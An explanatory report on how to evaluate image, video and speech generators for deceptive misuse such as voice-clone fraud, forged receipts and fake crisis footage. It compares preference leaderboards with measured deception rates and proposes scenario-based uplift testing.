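# Measuring dangerous capabilities in image, video and audio generators

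## What these generators can do and how they are usually tested

Image, video and speech generators are machine-learning models that produce pictures, footage or sound, usually from a written description called a prompt. Most current generators also accept reference files, such as photographs of a person or a recording of a voice. People use these models for advertising, illustration, dubbing and audiobooks. They can also produce a photograph of an event that never happened, an invoice that no company issued, or a phone message in the voice of someone who never recorded it. Most of the usual tests measure how good the output looks or sounds, not how much it helps someone deceive others.

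### What goes in and what comes out

A user of an image generator such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 types a description or uploads a picture, then asks for changes in ordinary language as often as needed. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) uploaded a line chart and asked for a raccoon scientist studying it. The model returned the chart with a cartoon raccoon at a desk in front of it, and the chart's title and axis labels were still legible. People and businesses make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *OpenAI launches Images 2.5 with faster editing tools*.

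In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the image generators available on 1 October 2026 and pointed out that a model able to render legible text lets a forger produce notices, invoices, receipts and screenshots as well as scenes. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference photos and keeps up to five characters consistent across pictures, so an operator can place the same real person in a series of invented scenes. Agreement between pictures made from the same references is weak evidence that any of them is true. Some models also search the web while generating an image, and can put a real street sign into a picture of an incident that never took place.

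These descriptions come mostly from vendors, and Wu and colleagues caution that the accuracy of lettering still varies with script, font size and layout. Vendors also continue to release new versions. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google moved its Pics editor to Nano Banana 2.1 in November, promising more realistic images, more precise edits and cleaner text.

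Video generators now produce sound along with the picture. By November 2026 built-in audio was a baseline expectation and clips typically ran 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). MAGI-2, which the Chinese company Sand.ai released that month, makes up to 30 seconds of high-definition video with dialogue, sound effects and music in a single pass. Users can supply up to ten images, five videos and five audio clips as references, according to Faisal's *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (2026). Kling 4.0, released in October, matches mouth movements to speech in several languages. It competes with Wan 3.0 and Seedance 2.5 without clearly beating them, according to gen-ai.news' *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page lists Veo, which makes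 video with audio, and the more general Gemini Omni. Google opened a short-video version, Gemini Omni Flash, to more developers in July, according to Business Today's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite with 4 second AI image generation* (2026).

A model offered on ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0* page can turn just one photograph and one audio clip into a video, up to 59 seconds long, of the person speaking and gesturing.

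Speech generators read a text aloud in a chosen voice. Many can also make a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, from a sample of their voice. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) needs a 30-second sample, and users can direct the delivery line by line, including laughs and sighs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*. Eleven v4, from the speech company ElevenLabs, covers more than 90 languages. It can take a voice recorded in one of them and produce speech in the others that has a native accent but is still recognisably the same voice, according to Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026), in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*. A faster version starts speaking after about 150 milliseconds, which is quick enough for live conversation.

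### Hosted services and downloadable weights

Some generators run only on computers that the developer controls. Users reach these hosted services through a website or programming interface, and the developer can refuse requests, filter results, mark the output and close accounts. Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately.

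| Output | Hosted services | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Images | GPT Image 2.5 (the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.5), Nano Banana family, Grok Imagine Image 2.0, Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro, Seedream 5.0 | Qwen-Image 2.1, Ideogram 4.0, HunyuanImage-3.0 |
| Video | Kling 4.0, Veo, Gemini Omni Flash, MAGI-2 | MAGI-2 Preview |
| Speech | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, Eleven v4 | Fish Audio's voice models |

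A downloadable model can be as useful to a forger as a hosted one, or more so. Alibaba's downloadable Qwen-Image 2.1 takes up to ten reference images, while its hosted Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro takes one to three. In video, an open-weights model is among the top three by viewers' votes in the November ranking from gen-ai.news. Sand.ai published the weights of a smaller MAGI-2 Preview in August and says it will soon publish those of the full model, according to 魏 and 鲁 (2026), in *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2视频生成模型*. In speech, Fish Audio gives its voice models away and charges companies for speed and reliability, according to Dina (2026), in *Fish Audio raises $52m to give voice AI away & charge enterprises*.

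A developer can also discontinue a hosted product. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the launch page for a video generator with synchronised dialogue, carries a notice that the product ended on 26 April 2026. Developers cannot withdraw weights that people have already copied. According to Wu and colleagues, the remaining limits on the user are then the licence, the cost of hardware and the law on distributing the results.

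### Capability, safeguards and harm

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what harm a model could help a given actor cause, rather than what the model does in ordinary use. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a dangerous capability as an impressive skill that materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. Under this definition, what matters is how much the model adds to the money, expertise and access the actor already has. An evaluator therefore needs a baseline, the best result the same actor could get without the generator under test, and looks for uplift, the rise in the actor's chance of success over that baseline. The same generator may give a film studio's effects department almost no uplift, because its baseline is much higher than that of a teenager with a phone.

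People often confuse what a model can make, what its safeguards let through and what harm follows. Google's speech model, for example, has the capability to recreate a voice from 30 seconds of audio. Before it does so, the user must supply a recording of the voice's owner giving consent, and the system checks that this recording matches the sample. The consent check is a safeguard, as is anything else placed around a generator to stop harmful output, such as refusals, filters and account limits. Harm would occur later, such as when a father hears his daughter's cloned voice on the phone and sends money to a stranger.

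If Google's service refuses a tester's request to clone an unwilling person, the tester learns something about the consent check but not how good the clone would have been. Users who download a model's weights control the software around it, so results that depend on a hosted service's filters do not apply to them. A good forgery also does not cause a loss by itself. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a fabricated payment screenshot costs a company money only if its accounting team accepts the image instead of checking the transaction records.

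Experiments in biology illustrate the gap between capability and harm. In one study that CSIS reports, non-experts using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial of 153 participants in a real laboratory found that AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work. Similarly, a generator may produce a good-looking forgery, but a clerk, relative or voter still has to believe it and act on it.

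### Why text models are easier to test

If a language model writes a program to sort a list of dates, a tester can run the program on prepared examples and see whether it passes or fails. Two testers will reach the same verdict, and a computer can score thousands of such tasks without anyone reading the code. CSIS observes that AI training disproportionately favours skills that are easy to validate, and gives coding as an example.

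How convincing a generated image is depends on who sees it. If an image generator produces a fake letter from a bank, a customer glancing at a phone may accept it, but a bank employee may notice that the reference number has the wrong format. Someone with no account there has no reason to read past the logo. Testers therefore need to specify who is looking, what they know and what they are about to decide before they can measure how convincing the letter is.

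Whether an output can be graded against an answer key doesn't depend only on whether it is text. Persuasive writing has no answer key, and software can check some properties of an image, such as whether a letter shows the account number that the prompt asked for. But these checkable properties seldom determine whether a fake succeeds.

### The usual measures

Automatic quality scores compare generated output with real examples. The best known for images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the score compares the mean (μ) and covariance (Σ) of those lists for a set of real pictures (r) and a set of generated ones (g):

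FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

A lower FID score means the two sets of images are more alike. Because FID describes a whole set, testers cannot use it to judge whether any single picture would pass as real. For speech, developers commonly run a transcription program on the output and count the words it gets wrong.

Prompt-following scores measure whether the output contains what the user asked for. Many use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to calculate how closely the image matches the prompt. A forged bank letter scores well if it looks like a bank letter, even if no customer would believe it. These scores also have weaknesses as measures of general progress. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Generation in the New Era* that FID and CLIP-based scores are increasingly insufficient, and that current evaluations favour appearance over structure,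 consistency, and cause and effect.

In preference tests, people see or hear two outputs and pick the one they like better. Ranking sites convert these votes into Elo scores, which are fitted so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. MAGI-2 tied for first place in an image-to-video ranking run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 1163. ElevenLabs reports that about 75% of listeners in blind comparisons preferred Eleven v4 to competing models. Neither figure measures whether people mistook the output for real.

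Safety benchmarks for overtly harmful content send a generator a fixed list of prompts for violent, sexual or hateful material and count how often it returns such material. On a hosted service, this largely tests the safeguards. These benchmarks also miss most of the fakes discussed here. A counterfeit invoice, for example, contains nothing violent or obscene for a content filter to detect.

### How much testing there has been

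The fullest count of safety tests is now out of date, since it covers only evaluations published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a review from Google DeepMind, searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and developers' system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. It found more than 200 evaluations that had been run on a generative system. The vast majority tested text alone. Few dealt with images or with images and text together, four covered audio output, and none covered video.

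The search covered only public, English-language work, so it left out tests that developers ran but never published. The reviewers found tests for harmful video, such as extremist material on YouTube, but none that anyone had applied to a generator.

The evaluations were also spread unevenly across subjects. Rauh and colleagues put 95 under representation and toxicity, which covers stereotyping and hateful content. Malicious use, which covers fraud and deepfakes, had among the fewest. Most evaluations examined only a model's output, and few studied how people respond to it. Scoring an image alone would reveal little about effects like those in one of the review's examples, in which a generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter, several news outlets reported the explosion as fact, and the US stock market briefly fell.

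As a stopgap, the reviewers suggested converting speech, images and video into text so that existing text evaluations could apply. They also recognized that this approach is limited. A transcript of a cloned voice, for example, doesn't capture the sound of the voice, which is what deceives listeners.

The count predates every model release named above. Researchers have since added tests aimed more directly at deception, including FVH-Bench, which covers fabricated documents and images, and controlled experiments on how people read synthetic radiographs. There is still no common benchmark. In their October 2026 review of image generators, Wu and colleagues conclude that vendors' specifications allow a comparison of features, but that comparing safety directly would require shared benchmarks.

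## What preference rankings can and cannot say about danger

Preference rankings are the closest thing to a common benchmark for image, video and speech generators. They cover most well-known models, and anyone can look them up for free. An evaluator who can test only five generators out of fifty would save a lot of work if the five highest-ranked also produced the most deceptive output.

### How votes become scores

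Sites that rank models by votes are usually called arenas, and voters don't see which two models they are comparing. Arena (2026), founded by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has separate boards for making images from text, editing images, making video and editing video. Its image-to-video board, where models animate a still picture, had collected 2,699,223 votes on 51 models by 1 December 2026. Artificial Analysis runs arenas for images, video and speech.

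A model's plain share of wins would be a poor score, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look too good. Arenas therefore usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each generator a positive strength p and assumes that

P(A beats B) = pA / (pA + pB)

A generator three times as strong as its opponent should win three votes in four. To get the familiar Elo scale, borrowed from chess, write each strength as a power of ten, so that pA = 10^(A/400), where A is now the model's score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by pA gives

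P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 100 points means that the higher-scoring model should win 64% of votes, a gap of 124 points means 67%, and a gap of 400 points means 91%. The formula also runs backwards:

A − B = 400 × log10(P / (1 − P))

ElevenLabs' own comparisons, in which 75% of listeners preferred Eleven v4, would thus put it about 191 points above a single competitor. Small gaps reflect only slight preferences. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reports that GPT Image 1.5 led Arena's text-to-image board in February 2026 with 1,248 points to the runner-up's 1,237, an 11-point lead that amounts to winning 52 votes in 100.

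Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. At the best fit, the formula predicts the same number of wins for each model as it had in the votes. An older method updates the scores after every vote. The winner gains K × (1 − P) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where P is the probability the formula had given to that win and K sets the step size. With K at 64, a win between two equally rated models moves each by 32 points. The names for the scores also vary. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Arena, renamed its "Elo rating" column "Arena score" without changing the calculation.

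Both methods assume that a single score can describe each model. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, the formula predicts that A will beat C in 76%, even if no one has compared A with C. A single score can't show that a model is excellent at shaky phone footage and mediocre at everything else. Such a model would rank in the middle of the leaderboard, even though shaky phone footage may be all a forger needs.

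### Why a high score is not a deception rate

An Elo score has no zero point. Adding 500 to every model's score leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so whoever runs the leaderboard has to pick a reference. Around August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* fixed Seedance 1.5 pro at 1,000 points, and ByteDance's newer Seedance 2.0 scored 1,191. A later version, *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, fixes Kling 3.0 Pro instead, and Seedance 2.0 scores 1,121. The 70-point drop reflects the change of reference, since Seedance 2.0's lead over Kling 3.0 Pro was 119 points on the first board and 121 on the second.

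Scores also change as votes accumulate and new competitors arrive. Seedance 2.0 ranked first on Arena's image-to-video board on 8 April 2026 with 1,449 points, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026). On 1 December it had 1,479 points and ranked seventh. Percentages of a score are meaningless on such a scale. Arena describes the best open-weights video model, MiniMax H3, as reaching 99% of the frontier score, since it has 1,495 points and the leader has 1,510. If Arena had subtracted 1,000 points from every model's score, the same votes would have put MiniMax H3 at 97%. The 15-point gap means that MiniMax H3 should win about 48% of votes against the leader.

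Real recordings could give arena scores the fixed reference point they lack, but arenas don't normally include them. Without them, the scores could look the same whether every model on the leaderboard fools almost everyone or none fools anyone.

Arena voters also know that both outputs are synthetic, so they have no reason to ask whether the event happened. They can reward dramatic lighting or a sweeping camera movement that would make viewers suspicious if the clip were presented as news footage. Someone who receives a clip from a relative starts by assuming it is real and may never look for faults.

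The prompts used in preference rankings come from people trying out a product or from a firm's test set. *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article on the launch of Artificial Analysis' text-to-image board, describes the contest as being about how well pictures reflect their prompts. Few voters will have asked for a picture of a damaged parcel to support a refund claim, and those who did could not check whether a retailer would pay. Speech arenas have a similar gap, because a listener who prefers one synthetic narrator to another has not compared either with a particular person's voice.

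Different voters can reverse a ranking. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reported that in spring 2026 Seedance 2.0 narrowly led both of Arena's main video boards, while Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 led three of the four video categories at Artificial Analysis. Each board's margins of error describe how much a score might shift with more votes of the same kind, but they don't cover different voters or a different question.

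### When attractive faces beat real photographs

Personal taste also affects votes. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) measured how much it could matter by mixing real photographs with generated faces. They recruited 51 people online and excluded four who had revoked consent or not finished the survey, leaving 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, some by image fidelity or quality and others by aesthetic preference. They told participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The other two came from RelayDiffusion, a face generator. After the ranking, every participant rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

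The researchers first compared rankings of the two real photographs in each set, because a generator's mistakes could not explain a preference between them. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they judged by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by taste (p = 0.0006). Asking about fidelity made the effect smaller (p = 0.028).

Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard with two competitors. From each set they took the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face. The photographs had an average attractiveness rating of 34.1, and the generated faces 67.9. Both sides started at 1,500 points, with K at 64, and the researchers averaged the final scores over 10,000 random orderings of the comparisons. The generated faces finished with 1,561.9 points and the photographs with 1,438.1. That gap of about 124 points corresponds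 to the generated face winning two votes in three. The gap was 117 points among participants judging fidelity and 131 among those judging by taste.

The result was much weaker when the selection was reversed, so that more attractive photographs (rated 63.5 on average) competed with less attractive generated faces (rated 53.7). The photographs led by only 1,505.8 to 1,494.2, or about 52% of votes, and the generated faces were still ahead by about three points among participants judging fidelity. But the difference in attractiveness was only 10 points in this contest, compared with 34 in the earlier one, so the two results are not directly comparable. When the researchers varied the difference, the photographs' score tended to rise with their relative attractiveness.

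The choice of pairs largely decided the winner, and participants were never asked which faces were real, so the first result alone does not show that this generator's faces surpass real ones. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have given higher ratings to faces they had already favoured. Mannering and colleagues offer the simulation as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as an estimate of how far any existing leaderboard is wrong. The study's 47 participants, one collection of portraits and one generator would hardly be enough to support such an estimate.

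The same taste also shapes the models, because developers often train generators on human preferences or on the scores of a second model that predicts them. Mannering and colleagues found that ten of the 18 models on Arena's open-weights text-to-image board in August 2026 had been trained this way and three had not; they could not tell from the documentation for the other five. In one experiment, they asked the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the generation to raise its score from a preference-predicting model. The average attractiveness of the results, estimated by software on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

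A generator that beautifies every face may win more votes but produce worse likenesses, because most people a fraudster would want to imitate do not look like celebrities. It could therefore rank higher while being less dangerous for impersonation.

### Do higher-ranked models deceive more?

There is still a good argument for looking at rankings, because many of the faults that lose a generator votes also reveal that its output is synthetic. Examples include a hand that merges with a cup, a crowd that flickers, and a voice that stresses the wrong word. Removing these faults will probably raise a generator's ranking and help it fool more people. FVH-Bench also reports a link between generation quality and harm.

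The argument can be tested directly on any model that has both an arena score and a deception rate. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports deception rates for nine generators on its video benchmark, RA-Bench. Reviewers labelled silent clips of crisis events "real", "generated" or "uncertain". The table shows the share of "real" labels beside scores from two image-to-video leaderboards, with dashes for missing scores.

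| Generator in RA-Bench | Deception rate | Artificial Analysis, with sound, about August 2026 | Arena, 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.9% | 1,191 | 1,479 (7th) |
| Kling 3.0 Standard | 47.7% | 1,066 | – |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 37.2% | 1,084 | 1,443 (13th) |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 34.8% | – | – |
| Hailuo 2.3 Fast | 31.8% | – | 1,263 (for Hailuo 2.3) |
| LTX-2.3 | 30.3% | 952–955 | – |
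| Wan 2.2 Lightning | 28.5% | – | – |
| Wan 2.2 | 27.0% | – | 46th of 51 |
| OmniWeaving | 19.5% | – | – |

Seedance 2.0 led Arena in April, and reviewers recognised its clips as generated less often than any other model's, catching 40.7% of them. The four models with a current Arena position rank in the same order by deception rate. On the Artificial Analysis board, one pair is out of order. HappyHorse-1.0 scores 18 points more than Kling 3.0 Standard, but reviewers took Kling's clips for real considerably more often. Two of the missing Artificial Analysis scores appear in a compilation by the vendor Magic Hour (2026), which in April listed Runway Gen-4.5 at 1,264 and Hailuo 2.3 Fast at 1,246, the same order as their deception rates.

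This looks encouraging, but four models are very few. If ranks and deception rates were unrelated, four models would still line up perfectly one time in 24. They would agree as well as they do in the Artificial Analysis column, with at most one neighbouring pair swapped, one time in six. The two columns also aren't independent confirmations, since both include Seedance 2.0 and HappyHorse-1.0. The perfect match on Arena is partly due to the absence of Kling 3.0, which breaks the order on Artificial Analysis.

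If a leaderboard and a deception test ranked the same ten models, a rank correlation above about 0.65 would be unlikely to arise by chance. Even that correlation would mostly reflect differences in quality that are obvious without a leaderboard, like the one between Wan 2.2 and Seedance 2.0. Leaderboards help little with the harder task of telling which of the top models is most convincing. The first seven models on Artificial Analysis' later board score between 1,121 and 1,140 points, and their margins of error overlap.

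A lead of a given number of preference points does not correspond to a fixed difference in deception rate. On the August leaderboard, Seedance 2.0 is 125 points above Kling 3.0 Standard, and its deception rate is 4 percentage points higher. It is 107 points above HappyHorse-1.0, but their deception rates differ by 15 percentage points.

Some of this scatter may come from mismatched tests. RA-Bench's clips have no sound, whereas the Artificial Analysis scores in the table come from videos with sound. The version of LTX-2.3 that Liang and colleagues ran from downloaded weights may also differ from the hosted versions on the leaderboard. Seedance's content filter blocked about a sixth of the requests, so its deception rate is based on fewer scenes than most of the others.

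Switching to a silent board doesn't fix the problem. In an early comparison by the vendor WaveSpeed, HappyHorse-1.0 has 1,392 points on Artificial Analysis' silent image-to-video board and Seedance 2.0 has 1,355. RA-Bench ranks them in the opposite order, so an evaluator who tested only the leader of the best-matched board would have picked the less deceptive of the two. By about August, Seedance 2.0 was third on the silent board and HappyHorse-1.0 was no longer in the top five.

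We also have reason to expect exceptions like Kling, because a vote combines several kinds of quality that may not all help a forger equally. Liang and colleagues measured some of these qualities separately, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as a detector. Clips that stayed closer to their starting photograph were harder for Gemini to detect. A rise in closeness across the middle half of the range was associated with a drop of 14.4 percentage points in the share of clips flagged. Aesthetic quality had no clear relation to whether Gemini flagged a clip. Gemini isn't a human viewer, so this is only a hint, but it suggests that two models could earn the same number of votes for qualities that aren't equally useful to a forger.

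### Three ways to make rankings more useful

The easiest fix is to treat a change of rank only as a reason to run a real test. The evaluator needs to decide in advance what gap in scores calls for a test, and to compare scores only within a single board, because they shift whenever the site changes its reference model. A strict rule might call for a test when the lower end of a new model's error range is above the upper end of the range for the strongest model tested so far. On Artificial Analysis' later board, this rule would skip all six models ranked above Seedance 2.0, because the upper end of its range is 1,139 and the highest lower end among the six is 1,124. It would be safer to test any new model whose range overlaps or lies above that of the strongest tested model.

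Even the looser rule would have missed Kling 3.0 Standard, which was fifteenth on the August board and had the second-highest deception rate in RA-Bench, so it makes sense to add a few models picked at random from the middle of the ranking. A low rank should never count as clearance, because a generator can become more useful to a fraudster by accepting a voice sample or dropping a consent check, and these changes may not win it more votes.

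Arenas could also enter real recordings as competitors. On a video board, the organiser would take a real clip, give its first frame to each generator, and show voters the original beside one of the results, with both in the same resolution and file format. Fixing the score of real recordings at zero would give the scale a reference point that doesn't change when models are added or removed. Voters would prefer the real recording to the output of a generator at −191 three times out of four, and would choose a generator at zero as often as the real recording.

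However, a tie between real and generated items would only show that people liked them equally. In the study of faces, generated pictures beat photographs by 124 points because participants found them prettier. An organiser would have to match the real and generated items for attractiveness, subject and camera work. Professional portraits would be a poor comparison for a fake passport photo, as would polished news footage for a clip supposedly shot by a passer-by.

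The most direct fix is to keep showing voters pairs of clips but ask which one is real. NVIDIA's *Arena*, the guide to an in-house voting tool, recommends pairwise preference for subjective judgements that have no ground truth. Whether a clip is a real recording has a ground truth, so the organiser can count mistakes instead of opinions. If voters pick the generated clip as the real one 50% of the time, they can't tell the two apart. If they pick it 40% of the time, the Elo formula puts the generator 70 points below real recordings.

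Developers already run tests of this kind. ByteDance Seed had evaluators try to tell Seedance 2.0's output from real clips and used the results to tune the model's aesthetics. An outside evaluator could ask for the error rate from such a test, which would be more informative than a leaderboard rank.

Taste can still affect the answers, so the pairs still need to be matched. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues in which participants sorted faces into real and AI-generated. All the faces were real, but participants more often judged the attractive ones to be real. Voters also see a genuine recording beside the fake, while a victim who receives a single clip on a phone does not. An error rate measured on pairs therefore can't simply stand in for a deception rate measured on single items.

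## Defining the harm, the comparison and the decision in advance

Evaluators can't test the claim that a model "could deceive people" until they specify who would deceive whom, by what means, and into doing what. They also have to decide what to compare the model with and which result would change the decision to release it. They should write down these choices before testing starts, because once they have the results, they can easily find a comparison that makes the results look harmless.

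### Writing down the scenario

Cybersecurity researchers already break attacks down in this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes each attack by its actor, its target and its vector, which is the sequence of events that turns the threat into harm. The paper treats defences as part of the target, but for generated media it helps to list them separately, because a ten-second check by the victim may stop a fraud. It also helps to split the vector into the artefact (the fake itself), the channel that carries it and the action the actor wants. The table shows the resulting six fields for three invented cases.

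| Field | Cloned voice calling a relative | Forged receipt at a claims desk | False crisis footage on social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and resources | One fraudster with a laptop, a cheap subscription and 30 seconds of the daughter's voice from a public video | A policyholder with a phone, a free account and no design skills | Three people with a paid video generator and a dozen established accounts |
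| Artefact | A live voice that answers questions | A photo of a creased paper receipt for a $900 laptop | A 15-second clip, with sound, of a flooded hospital |
| Target | A relative: her father | An institution: an insurer's screening software and a claims handler | Strangers who live in the city |
| Channel | A phone call from an unknown number | The insurer's upload form | A short-video feed during a real storm |
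| Action sought | Send $2,000 within the hour | Pay the claim | Share the clip |
| Existing checks | Calling the daughter back, a family code word, the bank's payment warning | The screening software, the shop's sales records | Platform labels, local news, the hospital's own announcements |

The first row limits who may play the attacker and for how long. A professional designer who spends a week on a receipt can't show what a policyholder with a phone could do in an evening. The description of the artefact needs enough detail that two testers would make much the same thing. A clean PDF and a photo of a creased slip are both receipts, but a generator may be able to produce only one of them.

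The choice of target matters at least as much. A father knows his daughter's voice, so a stranger's opinion of the clone is poor evidence of how he would react. An expert knows what a genuine item looks like. Software applies the same test to every item, so an attacker who finds a way past it can use that method again. An institution combines people, software and rules, so a fake receipt that satisfies the claims handler may still be caught when a colleague phones the shop.

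The test should include the channel because a phone line removes much of the detail in a voice, and a small screen hides flaws that a large one would reveal. The channel is also where the harm usually begins. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) concluded from the literature that most harms from a generated likeness arise when someone distributes it, because the person who made it knows that it is artificial.

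The action should be something a tester can count, such as starting a transfer. Some studies stop before this point for ethical reasons. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played participants only the opening of phone scams and left out any request for money or data. Its results can show whether people recognise a synthetic voice, but not whether they would pay.

Researchers can easily overlook the checks people already use, because a participant in a laboratory usually can't hang up and phone a relative. *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025) reports on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94, who described calling family members directly, agreeing on code words and asking questions that only a relative could answer. These checks help only if the person becomes suspicious, which is less likely with a better clone.

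### Choosing which cases to test

No evaluator can test every combination of these fields, so it makes sense to start with misuse that has already happened. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) collected 191 cases of misuse reported between January 2023 and March 2024 and sorted them by tactic. The table gives the five tactics most relevant to image, video and speech generators. One case could involve several tactics, and the counts include cases involving generated text.

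| Tactic | What the actor does | Count | Most common media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Acts in the name of a real person | 56 | Audio (28), video (21) |
| Sockpuppeting | Creates people who do not exist, such as fake experts or activists | 48 | Text (18), images (17) |
| Falsification | Fabricates evidence, such as documents or pictures of events | 34 | Images (16), text (12) |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Makes sexual material with an adult's likeness | 24 | Images (11), video (11) |
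| Appropriated likeness | Uses or alters a real person's likeness in a static depiction | 20 | Images (12) |

Most of the misuse needed little technical skill, which is a good reason to start with low-skilled actors. In one case, though, fraudsters impersonated several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call and obtained $25 million.

The cloned voice in the first scenario is impersonation, and the receipt and the hospital clip are both falsification. Marchal and colleagues linked falsification to the manipulation of public opinion 14 times and to fraud only once. That low fraud count is a weak reason to skip testing the forged receipt, because their cases come from media reports, and a small insurance claim rarely makes the news, especially if nobody notices the forgery. They acknowledge that their data may miss covert misuse and cases with less noticeable harm. The figures also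 predate the current generators. Only two of the 34 falsification counts involved video, which is little evidence about misuse now that several companies sell 30-second clips with sound.

Past cases should therefore be only one reason for choosing a scenario. Murray and colleagues started from attacks that were already common, but also removed unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists sabotaging power plants, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help. The receipt meets that last standard because newer image generators can produce legible lettering.

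Intimate imagery needs a different kind of test, because a sexual image of a real person can harm them even if every viewer knows it is fake. A deception rate would not measure that harm.

### Realism, roles and a single risk score

Wu and colleagues argue that realism alone doesn't explain the risk, so the artefact field needs more detail than "as realistic as possible". Many false images have spread despite visible flaws because the story around them was urgent or politically convenient. A mediocre fake can also do damage inside a believable email thread. Wu and colleagues cite an Australian construction firm that paid AU$900,000 to fraudsters after someone compromised a supplier's email. A generator might have made the paperwork look better, but the fraud depended on access to the email account.

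Their framework starts from the decision that someone uses an image to justify. A picture of a document can be a template or a supposed record of payment, a disaster scene can illustrate an article or serve as proof that the disaster happened, and a portrait can show a fictional character or the alleged owner of a bank account. The danger comes when someone accepts the image as evidence and therefore transfers money, spreads a warning or opens an account. A tester should therefore present the fake as evidence. In the receipt test, participants should see the fake receipt attached to a claim, next to the policy and the customer's explanation, and decide whether to pay.

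If the danger depends so heavily on circumstances, a single risk score for a generator looks doubtful. Wu and colleagues did publish a formula for one in the April 2026 version of their review:

R = σ(w₁P + w₂T + w₃I + w₄G + w₅S − w₆C)

P stands for photorealism, T for accurate text, I for consistency of people and objects, G for the use of outside knowledge, S for speed and accessibility, and C for the strength of existing controls. Each has a weight w, and the function σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The weights were judgements and varied by field, with text counting for more in document fraud than in breaking news.

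In the October revision, Wu and colleagues object to a composite score because researchers have no shared tasks for measuring its components, no agreed weights, no figures for how often people encounter such fakes and no common measure of the outcome. If one model excels at lettering and another at faces, an evaluator could rank either first by changing the weights.

There is still a good case for using a single number. Murray and colleagues point out that a developer who measures only capabilities can't tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk, or whether the reduction is enough. They instead estimate the expected damage per year in dollars from the number of actors, the attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. A developer could use this figure to compare the value of a consent check for voices with that of a filter for receipts.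 Critics could also say exactly which estimate they dispute. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) similarly argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that common units help companies divide their safety spending consistently among different risks.

An estimate of annual losses is more useful than a weighted sum of qualities, which has no unit and cannot be checked against records of actual losses. But the estimate requires data on exposure and outcomes that Wu and colleagues find missing. Murray and colleagues filled these gaps with expert judgement. The nine experts they consulted on one scenario disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. For a generator, it seems best to report the chance of success separately for each scenario, because experiments can measure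 at least parts of it. If someone needs a total in dollars, the report should list the guesses behind it alongside the total.

### What to compare the generator with

Measuring uplift starts with choosing a baseline. For a phone fraudster, this is the most effective alternative to the generator being tested, which might be an older voice-cloning tool, a human impressionist or a text message.

Organizations use "uplift" to mean different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, while the UK AI Safety Institute has used it for studies of how bad actors could do harm with AI. A clear report names the system, the outcome, the population and the comparison, for example "the share of parents who start a transfer after a call made with this generator, compared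 with the share after a call made with the older tool".

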